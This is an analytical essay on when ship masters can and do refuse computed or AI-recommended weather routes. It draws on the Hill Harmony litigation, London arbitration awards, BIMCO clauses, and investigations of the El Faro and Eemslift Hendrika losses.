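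Most justified detours will also look wasted afterwards. Suppose a detour lowers the chance of the $20 million loss from 1.2% to 0.2%. On average it prevents $200,000 of losses, almost seven times its cost. But 99 times out of 100, the direct route would have had the same outcome. If a master makes five detours a year for 30 years, and each is barely justified, with a 1-in-680 chance of preventing an accident, there is an 80% chance that none of them ever prevents one.

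*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes this difficulty in a study of process improvement in companies. Later weather data can show how high the waves were on the direct route, but they can't show whether the deck cargo would have shifted. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* models a related problem with medical examples. A supervisor who learns whether a machine was right only after acting, such as performing a biopsy, may keep overruling it and never find out which of them is better. The supervisor may also come to believe, wrongly, that the machine is better.

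A company that reviewed 100 detours of the 1% kind together would find that they cost $2.95 million and prevented, on average, one $20 million loss. If it reviews each detour separately, about 99 will appear to have achieved nothing, and it can't identify the one that prevented the loss. The master has to explain the detours one at a time, often to people who influence the next contract.

Suppose a master considers an awkward review 1% as bad as an accident. The master then gains from a detour only if it cuts the risk of an accident by at least about 1 percentage point, nearly seven times the reduction that would justify the detour for all the parties together. A detour that cuts the risk by half a point is therefore worth making for the parties as a whole but not for the master. A master who fears for the lives of the crew will weigh an accident far more heavily, and so will make a detour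 for a smaller reduction in risk.

If the office questions masters only when they depart from the AI's recommended route, accepting the route is easier than refusing it. Companies can make the choice fairer by reviewing agreements too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring people to give reasons for agreeing with an AI's recommendation as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. On a ship, a master would then have to explain why the direct route through a forecast storm was acceptable.

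### Blame after an accident

A master who accepts a computed route avoids that review but remains responsible for the voyage. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation.

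One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Plant managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Early news reports still blamed the accident mainly on human error.

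Her other main case, the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, is a closer parallel to the master's position. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. All 228 people on board died. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on that model, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Elish points out that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

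American rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the "final authority" over its operation, and courts have consistently upheld this. The ship master's overriding authority also combines power with responsibility. When a supplier says that the master makes the final decision, it confirms the master's right to refuse, but it can also point to the master's responsibility if the route leads to an accident.

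Elish's article is about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. She notes that highly automated aircraft have made air travel much safer, and she doesn't argue that operators are always blamed unfairly. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the technicians had no way to see the malfunction. Investigators traced the fault to the machine's software, and the press reported a computer error.

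The idea also fits some masters better than others. The Air France pilots had less than five minutes to save the aircraft, while a master may have days to consider a storm. A master who had a clear warning, a safe alternative and the company's support had control, and it would be fair to hold that master responsible. The idea fits better if the warning came too late or the office had punished earlier detours.

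The prospect of blame can help, because a master with more to lose from an accident has more reason to check the route. In Aghion and Tirole's model, too, a higher stake leads to more checking. But blame doesn't give the master a better forecast or more time, and if only the master is blamed, the people who chose the wave limit have little reason to change it.

### What a usable veto requires

Counting refusals is a poor way to measure a master's real authority. Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates may not propose what they expect the boss to reject. If shore staff know that a master always avoids 5-metre waves, they may enter a lower limit for that ship. That master would then have a record of perfect compliance with a plan that reflects the master's own judgement. A master who is afraid to object could have the same record.

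A more useful question is whether a master who needed to refuse could have done so. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI, proposes a similar test. It treats human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation or take it to someone more senior. The arguments about cost and blame add two conditions for a ship's master, concerning money and employment.

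| Condition | What the master needs | Evidence that it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The forecast, its uncertainty and the limits used to compute the route | The master did not know about a danger that people ashore could see |
| Time | A chance to check the route while a safe alternative is still open | The advice or warning arrived after the last practical point for a detour |
| Competence | The skill to judge the route and plan another without the software | The master had the data but misread the danger |
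| A bearable cost of refusal | A price in money, effort and argument that does not deter a reasonable detour | The master recognised the danger but kept going to avoid the cost or a dispute |
| Protection afterwards | Secure pay and future work after a reasonable refusal, even one that looks wasted | The company punished or replaced a master who had refused |

Skill at checking matters even when the information is available. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose between doing a task themselves, checking an AI's work and accepting it unchecked. A small difference in the ability to spot errors can abruptly change which option a worker chooses. Workers who are good at checking become more valuable with AI, while weaker checkers may rationally delegate too much and perform worse than before.

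The first three conditions determine whether the master recognises a bad route, and the last two determine whether the master can risk refusing it. One missing condition can keep the master from using the veto. A secure contract doesn't help a master who learns of the storm too late, and an expert with days to decide may still accept a dangerous route to keep a job.

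## Court and arbitration rulings on masters who refused a route

When a master takes a longer route than the charterer ordered, the charterer usually deducts the extra hire and fuel, the owner claims the deduction back, and arbitrators decide whether the master had a good enough reason. The master is not normally a party to the case, but owners learn from these rulings what a refusal can cost them, and masters depend on owners for work.

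### The two voyages of the *Hill Harmony*

The leading English case concerns the *Hill Harmony*, a ship built to carry loose dry cargo such as grain or ore. Whistler had the ship on time charter and sub-chartered it to the Japanese shipping line Kawasaki, so Whistler owed Kawasaki the duties of an owner. In early 1994 the charterers twice ordered the ship from Vancouver to Japan. On the advice of Ocean Routes, a weather routing service, they told the master to take the great circle route, the shortest path over the globe, which curves north across the Pacific. Both times he sailed further south along the rhumb line, which keeps a constant compass direction.

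The first voyage took about 7.7 days longer and covered an extra 1,200 miles, according to *Rhumb Line or Great Circle?*, a commentary in Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly. The second took four days longer and covered an extra 900 miles. At 13 knots a ship sails 1,200 miles in less than four days, so the distance alone can't explain the first delay. *The Hill Harmony*, a later note in the same journal, puts the charterers' claim at almost $90,000 for hire and fuel, or about $7,700 for each day lost across the two voyages.

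The master refused the northern route because he had met heavy weather on it the previous October. Accounts of that earlier voyage differ. *Time Charter* (2000), a report by the shipowners' mutual insurer Steamship Mutual, mentions typhoons and substantial damage to the ship. *Rhumb Line or Great Circle?* describes the damage as unspecified and the master's written statement as "somewhat sketchy". The arbitrators heard no oral evidence.

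The charter used the New York Produce Exchange (NYPE) form, a standard contract for time charters. Clause 8 requires the master to sail with "the utmost despatch" and to follow the charterers' orders "as regards employment". Another term left the owner responsible for navigation. The charter also included the Hague-Visby Rules, an international code on carrying goods by sea, which excuse the carrier for losses caused by the master's errors in navigation.

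Much therefore depended on whether the law classified the choice of route as employment or navigation. *Rights to Routes*, an article written before the final appeal, explains that if it was employment, the master had to obey unless he could justify refusing, for example on safety grounds. If it was navigation, he could choose his own route, and the owner would not be liable even if the master had chosen carelessly.

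### Two courts for the owners, then a reversal

The case went through four stages.

| Stage | Classification of the route | What could justify the southern route |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrators, by a majority | Employment | A good reason, which one rough voyage did not supply |
| High Court | Navigation | No justification needed |
| Court of Appeal, 1999 | Navigation | An honest concern for the ship's safety |
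| House of Lords, 2000 | Employment | A sound reason connected with safety |

The majority of the arbitrators wanted more evidence of why the ship could not have taken the northern route. They also rejected the defence of navigational error, because the master had chosen his route before he sailed and had not altered course at sea.

In the High Court, Mr Justice Clarke treated orders about where a ship goes as employment and orders about how it gets there as navigation. An order to unload at port A instead of port B concerned employment. An order to pass on one side of an island, or to use one channel instead of another, concerned navigation, and so did an order to cross the Pacific by the great circle. UK P&I Club's *Hill Harmony*, a note by another mutual insurer, points out that on this view the master could take any route, justified or not.

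The Court of Appeal agreed with the result but put more weight on the master's purpose. He had honestly chosen the southern course to protect the ship from bad weather, so the decision was one of navigation even though he made it in port. *Rights to Routes* complained that charterers without a special clause would now be "at the mercy of masters".

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed both decisions on 7 December 2000. Lord Hobhouse relied mainly on the owner's promise of utmost despatch, meaning a prompt voyage, as the extracts in Steamship Mutual's *Time Charter* (2001) show. The northern route was the shortest and the master had no good reason for avoiding it, so the order to take it required only what the owner already owed. That made it "academic" whether the choice of route was a matter of employment or navigation, but Lord Hobhouse answered the question anyway.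 He said the choice of an ocean route is normally a matter of employment, because it affects the ship's schedule and earnings. Lord Bingham agreed that charterers may specify the route as well as the destination, subject to safety and the terms of the contract.

Two facts counted heavily against the master. Over three months, 360 ships had used the northern route, and nobody had shown that any other route was usual. The arbitrators had also found that he had no rational justification for refusing the northern route. Lord Hobhouse added that wanting calm water is not a good reason for a detour, since shipbuilders design ships to sail safely in heavy weather.

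The excuse for navigational error did not help the owner either, because it did not cover a choice not to perform these duties. The arbitrators distinguished planning in port from steering at sea. There was a precedent for this in a 1920 case, in which a judge held that a route chosen in harbour could not be an error of navigation. According to Brick Court Chambers' *Negligence, Incompetence, Deviation and Unseaworthiness*, Lord Bingham thought that judge had stated the principle wrongly. A master's decision in port can therefore count as navigation, but the choice of ocean route normally does not.

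The Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords as the highest court, has since narrowed the excuse further. Teare's *Seaworthiness, negligent navigation and safer ships* explains that the court refused in *The Libra* to treat passage planning as an act of navigation for which the carrier is exempt from liability. An owner can therefore face a claim from the charterer if the master rejects a sound route without good reason, or from the cargo's owners if the master accepts a defective plan and the ship is damaged.

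### The orders a master may still refuse

The Lords left the master responsible for the safety of the ship, crew and cargo. A master may refuse an order that exposes the ship to a risk "which the owners have not agreed to bear", and in extreme situations must refuse it.

The duty to refuse comes from cases about unsafe ports. Many charters oblige the charterer to send the ship only to safe ports. West P&I's *Charterparty Considerations* gives the classic test from *The Eastern City* (1958). Barring abnormal events, a port is safe only if the particular ship can reach, use and leave it without dangers that good seamanship can't avoid. A master who sees that a port fails this test can't enter anyway and expect the charterer to pay for the damage. Skuld's *Indemnity Claims Arising Under Charters* advises that the master may be obliged to refuse orders that endanger the ship or its cargo.

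A master who is unsure about an order can also wait. In *The Houda*, the Court of Appeal held that a master may delay for a reasonable time before complying with an order. The court asked what a reasonably prudent person would have done. Commentary in the legal database i-law adds that in wartime the master may have a duty to delay and find out whether an order is genuine. The right to wait helps a master who doubts a computed route but has not yet found a better one. It helps less at sea, because a storm keeps moving while the master asks questions.

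Lord Hobhouse's phrase makes the right to refuse a route depend on the contract. An owner who lets a ship trade across the North Pacific in winter has accepted ordinary winter storms, so a master who wants to avoid one needs a further reason, such as an exceptional forecast or a weakness in the ship. SOLAS V/34-1, by contrast, protects any decision the master professionally judges necessary for safety. The treaty can therefore bar a charterer from stopping a detour that the owner must still pay for under the contract.

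### How much danger a master has to show

The ruling is easy to defend on its facts. The master's only stated reason was one rough crossing months earlier, which he cited again for a voyage that began in April. He did not point to a forecast, a defect in the ship or a problem with the cargo.

The division of costs also supports the Lords' ruling. If every honest preference for calmer water counted as navigation, owners would benefit from excessive caution and time charterers would pay for it. Charterers are tempted instead to favour a short route even when it is dangerous. The Lords dealt with both problems by letting the charterer choose the route and the master refuse it for a sound safety reason.

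It is difficult to show that a master's reason for refusing a route was sound. UK P&I Club warns that owners who can't justify their master's decision will bear the risk of it. According to a digest of *Whistler International Ltd v Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha Ltd (The Hill Harmony)*, the master's own perception of safety "was not determinative". The owner is therefore likely to lose when the evidence is thin, as it often is for an accident that did not happen.

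The two detours cost about $45,000 each on average. If an accident would cost $20 million, as in the earlier examples, a $45,000 detour pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 1 in 444. If the northern route carried that much extra risk, there would still be a 44% chance that all 360 ships would cross without such an accident. The traffic shows that the route was normal, which is what the contract required, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters, and the master's single bad crossing is even weaker evidence.

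*"Employment" From Calm Waters to War Zones* (2005), an article in the Tulane Law Review, criticises the balance the Lords struck, concluding that recent English cases "load the dice in favour of the charterers". It argues that the owner carries the risk of accidents while the ship trades for the charterer's benefit.

American arbitrators considered the same conflict before the Lords did. In *The Andros Mentor*, decided in New York in 1985, a charterer told the master to follow a weather routing service from Vancouver to the Philippines. The master instead followed the owner's routing service on a more southerly route, about 688 miles longer, because he thought from his experience of the Pacific that it would be safer and more economical. The charterer deducted hire for the extra time.

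According to the textbook Time Charters, in *Conduct of Officers; Supercargo; Sailing Directions; Log; Ventilation of Cargo*, the panel reasoned that because the charterer carries the risk of delay from bad weather, it may choose a routing service and give the master written sailing directions, which the master has an implied duty to follow. But the duty is not absolute, and the panel called the master "the sole judge" of the best and safest course, who should consider the interests of the owner and the charterer as well as the safety of the ship, cargo and crew. This gives the master much more freedom than the Lords' later approach, because a sole judge does not have to convince anyone else that the decision was right.

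New York panels have not always sided with the master. In *Reefer Express Lines v Cool Carriers*, a case the House of Lords referred to, the arbitrators held that a master could not take a longer route against the charterers' orders. UK P&I Club considers the facts of that case less favourable to the charterers than those of the *Hill Harmony*. A deviation to avoid a specific danger has been easier to defend. *Reflections on speed and performance claims (Part III)* (Krikris, 2025) reports that the panel in *The Areti S* rejected a charterer's claim because the master had used good judgement in deviating to avoid a hurricane. That charter expressly allowed deviations to save life and property.

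### Reasons recorded at the time

Two London awards from 2025 show what evidence now persuades arbitrators. In the first, London Arbitration 6/25, a ship was sailing from Terneuzen in the Netherlands to Jacksonville, Florida. The charterers recommended the shorter route around the north of Scotland, through the Pentland Firth. The master agreed and set off, but then turned back and went through the English Channel to avoid strong gale winds (Beaufort force 9) and waves of more than 10 metres.

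The charterers claimed damages and lost. Arghyrakis and Glover, in *Case Summaries*, report that the tribunal accepted the master's safety concerns as legitimate and held that his earlier agreement did not prevent him from turning back. Masters who receive a new computed route every day need that freedom, because a reasonable route can become dangerous within days.

The owners lost London Arbitration 11/25, which concerned a voyage from Qingdao, China, to Nanaimo, Canada. Their contract allowed a crew change on the way only at Nagasaki, Japan. They still asked the charterers' weather routing company for a route via Wakayama, another Japanese port, to change the crew there. The company supplied one, but on 12 September it advised a northerly course to avoid a developing storm. The master went through Japan's Kanmon Strait instead and described that route as quicker and safer.

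The charterers said the ship had sailed about 320 miles further, lost 1.192 days and burned an extra 21.297 tonnes of fuel. They withheld hire partly for this reason, and the owners claimed $73,945. The owners defended the master's choice by relying on *The Hill Harmony* and on a report from a second routing agency, which judged the Kanmon route preferable.

The arbitrator gave the retrospective weather report no weight, according to *Arbitration Ruling Rejects Retrospective Weather Report in Charterparty Dispute*, an account of the award by the law firm Lester Aldridge. The report's language was tentative, and the agency had written it six months after the voyage, so the master could not have relied on it when he chose the route. The owners had not mentioned safety when they requested a new route, and the routing company's report from the time showed that the storm would not reach the area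 until several days after the ship had passed. The arbitrator concluded that the owners had wanted a crew change all along, and ordered them to pay for the extra time and fuel.

That result is sensible because a company should not be able to invent a danger after the voyage. But the same approach can hurt a master who had a real concern and did not write it down. Routing software keeps a dated record of every recommendation without any effort from the charterer, while the master has to write down the reasons for refusing one, perhaps at night with a storm approaching and a small crew. A master who saves the forecast and sends the owner a two-line message about the expected waves will be in a far better position than one who explains the decision afterwards.

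### BIMCO's clauses on routing and evidence

Owners and charterers can settle some of these questions in the contract. BIMCO, a shipping association that drafts standard terms, responded to the Lords' decision with its *Weather Routeing Clause for Time Charter Parties 2006* (2006). Under the clause, the ship follows the customary route unless the charterers instruct otherwise, but the master may deviate if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the route will compromise the ship's safe navigation.

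Under this wording, the master has to show only that there were reasonable grounds for expecting the route to be unsafe, not that the ship would have suffered damage. An honest belief without such grounds is not enough, so the master of the *Hill Harmony* would probably still have lost.

Under a second paragraph, the master need not follow "weather routeing information" from the charterers but must comply with the routing service's reporting procedure. A master who rejects the advice therefore still has to send the service information that the charterer may later use to challenge that decision.

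The clause also distinguishes information from instructions. The master is free to decline a computed route that the charterers forward as advice. If they send it as an instruction, the first paragraph applies, and the master needs reasonable grounds connected with safety to refuse it. A master who receives an automated email with a route attached may not know whether it is advice or an instruction, and the safest response is to ask.

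BIMCO's *Evidence of Performance Clause 2006* deals with a related dispute, whether the ship was as fast and economical as the owner promised. It requires any calculation to use the route the ship actually took, so the extra miles a master sails to avoid a storm do not make the ship look slow. The charterer can still argue that the master should not have sailed them.

Under this clause, the ship's log is the evidence of the weather unless an independent weather routing service's final report "substantially" contradicts it. Data from a weather authority that belongs to the World Meteorological Organization must support the report. The clause does not define "independent" or specify who must appoint the service. A charterer could argue that a company it hired is independent because it is a separate business, and an owner could reasonably object.

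Without such a clause, London arbitrators have long preferred the weather recorded in the ship's log to the charterers' routing report, as West P&I notes. In London Arbitration 32/22, the tribunal found that the log exaggerated the sea and swell and that the routing company had used reliable sources. The charterers' analysis still failed, according to EGA Legal's *London Arbitration 32/22*, because the company had not applied the contract's definition of good weather. It had offset helpful currents against adverse ones and combined its wave data in a way that hid the direction of the swell. EGA Legal's *London Arbitration 15/23* describes another case, in which arbitrators doubted a routing company's analysis partly because it failed to recognise routine navigational alterations.

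The preference for the log helps a master much less in a dispute about a refused route, because the log records the weather only on the route the ship took. For the route it avoided, the tribunal has to rely on forecasts, later weather data and the routing company's model. In London Arbitration 11/25, the routing company's report on the storm was part of the evidence that defeated the owners.

### Routes produced by AI

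It seems that no published ruling has yet depended on the use of AI to choose a route. The summaries of the 2025 awards refer to weather routing companies and do not mention AI, although some of those companies may use it. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *London Arbitration 12/25* (2025) describes one of these cases, a dispute over whether a master could sail east of Madagascar against a routing company's advice. BIMCO's two clauses date from 2006, before today's AI tools.

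The reasoning in *The Hill Harmony* would probably apply unchanged to a route recommended by an AI tool. The Lords treated the route as the charterers' order even though Ocean Routes had recommended it, so it should not matter whether the recommendation came from a forecaster or a program. A master who objected only that a computer had chosen the route would have no safety reason for refusing it.

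AI could still change the evidence. A charterer with data on thousands of voyages can show within minutes how many ships used a route. That kind of evidence helped the charterers in the *Hill Harmony* a good deal more than any argument about the weather. But if most of those ships followed the same software, their number is weak evidence of what their masters thought of the route. An arbitrator would need to ask how many masters had judged it independently.

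A master could also use the software's figures to defend a refusal, by saving the 90%-confidence wave height from advice like ABB's and showing that it exceeded what the ship could safely handle. That record would be stronger evidence than a report written six months later, and the charterer could hardly dismiss a forecast from its own supplier.

The 2006 clauses do not specify whether each recalculated route counts as a new instruction. If a program revises the route every few hours, a charterer might claim that it does, and that the master must follow each revision or give reasons for refusing it. Contracts could avoid this by treating automated routes as advice unless a named person at the charterer's office confirms them as orders.

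### Disputes that never produce a ruling

Reported cases are a poor guide to how often masters refuse routes or how often they are right to do so. London arbitration is private, most commercial disputes settle, and publishers report only some of the awards. If a charterer accepts a detour without complaint, there is no dispute to report, so the cases over-represent refusals that someone contested.

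The sums are often too small to be worth disputing. Krikris notes that most disputes about speed and performance fall within the London arbitrators' small claims procedure, which the parties also used in London Arbitration 11/25. In *The Trinity Square*, the charterers deducted $22,702, or about $4,500 a voyage, for five voyages between Florida and Trinidad on which the master had taken a longer route in the hurricane season (*Tivat Shipping & Investment BV v Associated Transport Line Inc*, Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter, 1999). An owner might sensibly give up such a sum even with a good case, and then ask the master to take the shorter route next time. Any retaliation against the master would be a matter for employment law and would not appear in a charter dispute.

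Masters who obeyed and took a route they thought too dangerous are even harder to find in these records. If the ship arrives safely, nobody has a reason to sue. If it is lost, the case may reach a court, but the parties then have reasons to dispute whether the master was obeying anyone. The *Ocean Victory* was wrecked in October 2006 while leaving the Japanese port of Kashima in a gale. In *Gard Marine & Energy Ltd v China National Chartering Co Ltd*, the time charterers argued that, even if the port was unsafe, the loss was caused by the master's mistaken belief that he had been ordered to leave, or by his negligent navigation on the way out.

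## What accident investigations found about commercial pressure

Accident investigators can learn things about a lost ship that rarely reach an arbitrator. They question managers and former crew, read the emails between ship and shore, and sometimes recover a bridge recording. They look for causes rather than decide liability, and US law keeps Coast Guard casualty reports out of private lawsuits. Their reports are good evidence of what a master knew and did, but much less so of what the master feared would happen if the ship arrived late.

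### The last voyage of the *El Faro*

On 1 October 2015 the American cargo ship *El Faro* sank near the Bahamas in Hurricane Joaquin, killing all 33 people on board. The ship was 40 years old and carried containers and vehicles every week from Jacksonville, Florida, to San Juan, Puerto Rico. One TOTE group subsidiary owned it and another operated it and hired the crew, so the group set the schedule itself and there was no outside charterer to press for a shorter route.

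Two US agencies investigated the sinking of the cargo ship El Faro. The Coast Guard's *Steam Ship El Faro (O.N. 561732) Sinking and Loss of the Vessel* (2017) draws on 76 witnesses. *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017) gives the separate conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Both reports used the ship's voyage data recorder, which a Navy team retrieved from more than 15,000 feet down. The recorder held the last 26 hours of conversation on the bridge.

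The direct route to San Juan was about 1,100 nautical miles. A more sheltered route through the Old Bahama Channel added 160 miles, or eight hours at the ship's usual 20 knots. The master had taken the sheltered route in late August to avoid another storm, Erika. On 29 September an off-duty second mate, a bridge watch officer, texted him to ask how he planned to avoid Joaquin. He replied that he would take the direct route, and the second mate reminded him of the alternatives.

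The *El Faro* left its berth at 8:06 that evening, about an hour behind its usual time. The NTSB considered the departure reasonable because the master still had several ways to avoid the storm. But it also found that his planned straight course led directly into the storm's predicted path.

Early the next morning, the master and the chief mate, the officer next in rank, moved the course slightly south. They agreed that a larger change was not justified "for a 40-knot wind", according to the NTSB's illustrated digest of the investigation, *Sinking of the US Cargo Vessel El Faro*. At almost the same time, the bridge received a forecast of 75-knot winds and 90-knot gusts within 24 hours. Early that afternoon, the master emailed the company that he expected to pass about 65 miles south of the storm and be behind it by 8 the next morning.

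The master had further chances to turn away. That afternoon, a Coast Guard aircraft broadcast a hurricane warning while the ship was close to the Northeast Providence Channel, which offered another route. The master and the second mate both responded "Wow", but the ship kept its course. At about 7 pm he moved the track a little further south. The chief mate suggested going further, around the far side of Samana Cay. The master preferred a track with one course change instead of two because it was simpler for the officers on watch.

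The master left the bridge soon after 8 pm and did not return until 4:09 am. His officers telephoned him three times while he was away. At 11:05 pm the third mate told him that a new forecast had the hurricane moving towards their track. Eight minutes later the third mate called again to say he had calculated that at 4 am the ship would be 22 miles from the centre, in winds of 100 knots. He suggested turning south at 2 am, but the master did not authorise the turn. The third mate then told the seaman on watch that he trusted the master, but that being so close to such winds "doesn't even sound right".

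The second mate took over at midnight and plotted a route south to the Old Bahama Channel. At 1:20 am, after hearing on satellite radio that Joaquin had strengthened to category 3, she called the master and proposed turning south at 2 am. He told her to keep to the planned course. After her watch, she wrote to family and friends that the ship was heading into the hurricane.

By the time the master came back, the wind was making the ship lean to starboard. Seawater entered a hold through an open hatch, and vehicles broke loose. One of them probably smashed a seawater pipe. When the master turned the ship so that it leaned to port, the engine's oil pump most likely sucked in air, and the engine shut down. He ordered the crew to abandon ship at 7:29 am, and the recording ended ten minutes later.

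### Old storm data on a clear display

The master relied mainly on the Bon Voyage System (BVS), a program that displays the expected weather along a ship's route. BVS did not recommend a route. Its supplier also sold a routing service for avoiding heavy weather, but TOTE did not subscribe to it. The bridge also received written bulletins from the National Hurricane Center over the Sat-C satellite link.

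The bulletins arrived with little delay, but the hurricane data in BVS were usually about six hours older. BVS also sent its files only to the master's email account, so the data were older still by the time he downloaded them. The NTSB matched several of his downloads with the official bulletins that contained the same storm data.

| Download | Matching bulletin | Age of the storm data |
|---|---|---|
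| 30 September, 6:08 am | 29 September, 4:51 pm | About 13 hours |
| 30 September, 5:47 pm | 30 September, 10:56 am | About 7 hours |
| 1 October, 4:45 am | 30 September, 4:54 pm | About 12 hours |
| 1 October, 6:09 am | 30 September, 10:53 pm | About 7 hours |

The first file was especially out of date because the supplier had repeated the storm track from the night before. According to the US Coast Guard, the master and his officers did not know about the repeated track or the usual delay. BVS could also email storm updates, generally within an hour of a new official forecast, but nobody had switched on that feature for the voyage. The company had not effectively trained its officers to use the program.

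At 5:03 am, the master compared his latest download with a fresh bulletin and remarked that he was getting "conflicting reports" about the centre of the storm. Much of the conflict arose because one report was older than the other. The storm was to the east, but he thought it was to the north and that the ship had reached the safer side of the hurricane.

Even the most current information was imperfect. Joaquin moved further south-west than forecasters expected, and the bulletin that arrived at 4:47 am put the centre 11 miles from the ship when it was probably about 28 miles away. The NTSB still concluded that the ship had received enough information for sound decisions and that the master had not used the most current information.

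BVS had an advantage over written bulletins because it drew the storm and the ship's route on the same screen. An officer using a bulletin had to plot the positions by hand, as the third mate did before his second call. A master can easily give a clear picture more weight than it deserves, especially when he doesn't know how old its data are. Software that recalculates a route every few hours can create the same problem if it doesn't show the age of the forecast used for each new route.

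### Schedule pressure and the master's job

In finding 35, the NTSB reported "no direct evidence" that the company had applied pressure over the schedule, but added that "inherent pressure could have influenced the captain's decision" to carry on. The finding is hard to use because pressure that comes with a job leaves little evidence.

There is some circumstantial evidence of commercial pressure. TOTE tracked arrivals and departures in a spreadsheet, and a ship fully met its goal if it arrived or departed within a two-hour window. An eight-hour detour would have made the ship miss that window unless it made up the time or the company changed the schedule.

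The master also seems to have felt that he needed permission for a longer route. In his email of 30 September he asked to return from San Juan through the Old Bahama Channel and said he would wait for the company's reply before deciding. The director of ship management replied that the request was "understood and authorized". If the master thought he needed this approval, he was treating a safety decision as partly the office's. His offer to wait for an answer suggests that he did, though he may only have wanted the office to know when to expect the ship.

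His job was insecure too. His wife told investigators that a previous employer had dismissed him after he ordered two tugs to move a ship and the company disliked the bill. He had told TOTE that he had resigned. In 2015 TOTE rejected him for command of one of its new ships, decided after a second interview to offer him a post, and then changed its mind. The Coast Guard could not establish whether anyone had told him. Five days before the final voyage, he wrote to a relative that he still did not know whether he would get one of the new ships. On the last evening, the chief mate said he was in line for the chopping block, and the master replied, "Same here."

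Other evidence points away from schedule pressure. The master had used the longer route a month earlier, and the investigators report no criticism of him for it. The company approved the return detour within a few hours. Its managers complained that he was rarely seen on deck and that they were losing confidence in his leadership, but none of the complaints the US Coast Guard quotes concerned a late arrival or a long route. The Coast Guard listed twelve factors in the ship's approach to the hurricane, and schedule pressure was not among them.

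A simpler explanation is that the master expected to be south of the storm in winds of 40 or 45 knots, which would have made a large detour unnecessary. Worry about the schedule might have made him readier to accept a reassuring forecast, but the recording can't show this. gCaptain's *NTSB Determines Probable Cause of El Faro Sinking* quotes the investigators as saying that "we may never understand" why he did not heed his crew's concerns. Commercial pressure may have contributed to the loss of the *El Faro*, but the case is weak evidence that it did.

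### A master with authority and too little help

The master of the *El Faro* kept to the direct route, although he had the authority to turn away from the hurricane. Nobody ashore had ordered him to take that route, so a right to overrule the company would not have saved the ship. The NTSB found that the probable cause included his insufficient action to avoid the hurricane, his use of old weather information and his late decision to assemble the crew. It also found that poor oversight by the company and an inadequate safety management system had contributed.

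TOTE treated its masters as its main experts on navigation. One executive told investigators that nobody in the company formally oversaw navigation. Nobody ashore tracked the *El Faro*'s position relative to the storm, and the company had no heavy-weather plan for the ship. The ship's wind gauge had been unreliable for months.

The company had once been more involved. A former manager said that before 2014 the office normally knew a ship's route in advance if heavy weather was likely. He recalled telling one master to share his plans or be replaced within two hours. The threat was heavy-handed, given that a master has the final say on safety, but the office did learn where its ships were going. By 2015 it no longer expected masters to discuss their routes, even in hurricane season.

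SOLAS V/34-1 would have allowed the office to help. If a manager had telephoned with the storm's latest position, the master would have had better information and the same freedom to decide. But the regulation does not require anyone to provide that kind of support.

The officers on board gently challenged the master's plan. The third mate said that he "thought you might wanna take a look at" the forecast, and asked the master to verify his figures. Weener (2018) faulted the master for giving too little weight to the officers' suggestions, and the officers for not pressing them firmly enough, in *Examination of Reports on the El Faro Marine Casualty*, his testimony to Congress for the NTSB. Bridge resource management training teaches junior officers to question a superior when safety is at stake, and superiors to listen. Everyone on the bridge team except the master had completed such a course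 in 2013.

An officer on the *El Faro* would have found it difficult to bypass the master and contact the company. The ISM Code requires each company to name a "designated person" ashore whom the crew can contact about safety. But at sea, the crew needed the master's permission to use the satellite telephone, and he could read their emails before the ship sent them. A former crew member testified that people were reluctant to contact the designated person because they feared retaliation. Nothing on the recording suggests that the mates considered contacting the designated person that night. Still, any arrangement that relies on the crew to correct a mistaken master needs a means of communication that the master doesn't control.

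### Advice that a master declined

The master of the Dutch cargo ship *Eemslift Hendrika* did receive safer advice from someone ashore. In April 2021 the ship was carrying boats and heavy propulsion units from Bremerhaven, Germany, to Kolvereid, Norway. The master had joined it a few days earlier in Rotterdam, where the ship's co-owner advised him, without being asked, that he could shelter in the Norwegian fjords if the weather turned bad. The master took this as advice rather than an instruction and later stayed on the open sea.

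On 5 April the ship met a severe storm off Ålesund. Three of the propulsion units shifted in the hold and punctured ballast tanks, and the ship began to lean dangerously. Helicopters rescued all twelve people on board, but the last four had to jump into the sea first. The empty ship drifted to within seven nautical miles of the coast before a tug secured a line.

The master told the Maritime Disciplinary Court of the Netherlands (2022) that he had felt under pressure to meet his estimated time of arrival. He said the operations department of the shipping company, Amasus, set these times and had already issued one for the port after Kolvereid. The agent at that port was messaging him to ask when he would arrive. By his account, Amasus told him to confirm that he could be there and promised to sort it out on Monday.

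The court found it "incomprehensible" that the master felt pressured, since the co-owner had advised him to take shelter. But that advice was about the weather, and the master could still have felt pressured by the operations department's messages about the schedule. Advising caution does not remove the pressure if the arrival time stays the same. The court would have done better to ask whether anyone had told him he could arrive late.

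Still, his account is weak evidence that pressure caused the accident. He was defending himself, and the ruling cites no messages from the operations department to confirm it. He also gave other reasons for staying at sea. He thought conditions would be slightly better along the coast, and he remembered that on an earlier visit no pilot had been available and the authorities had refused him entry. The co-owner told the inspector that the Norwegians always let ships in during bad weather.

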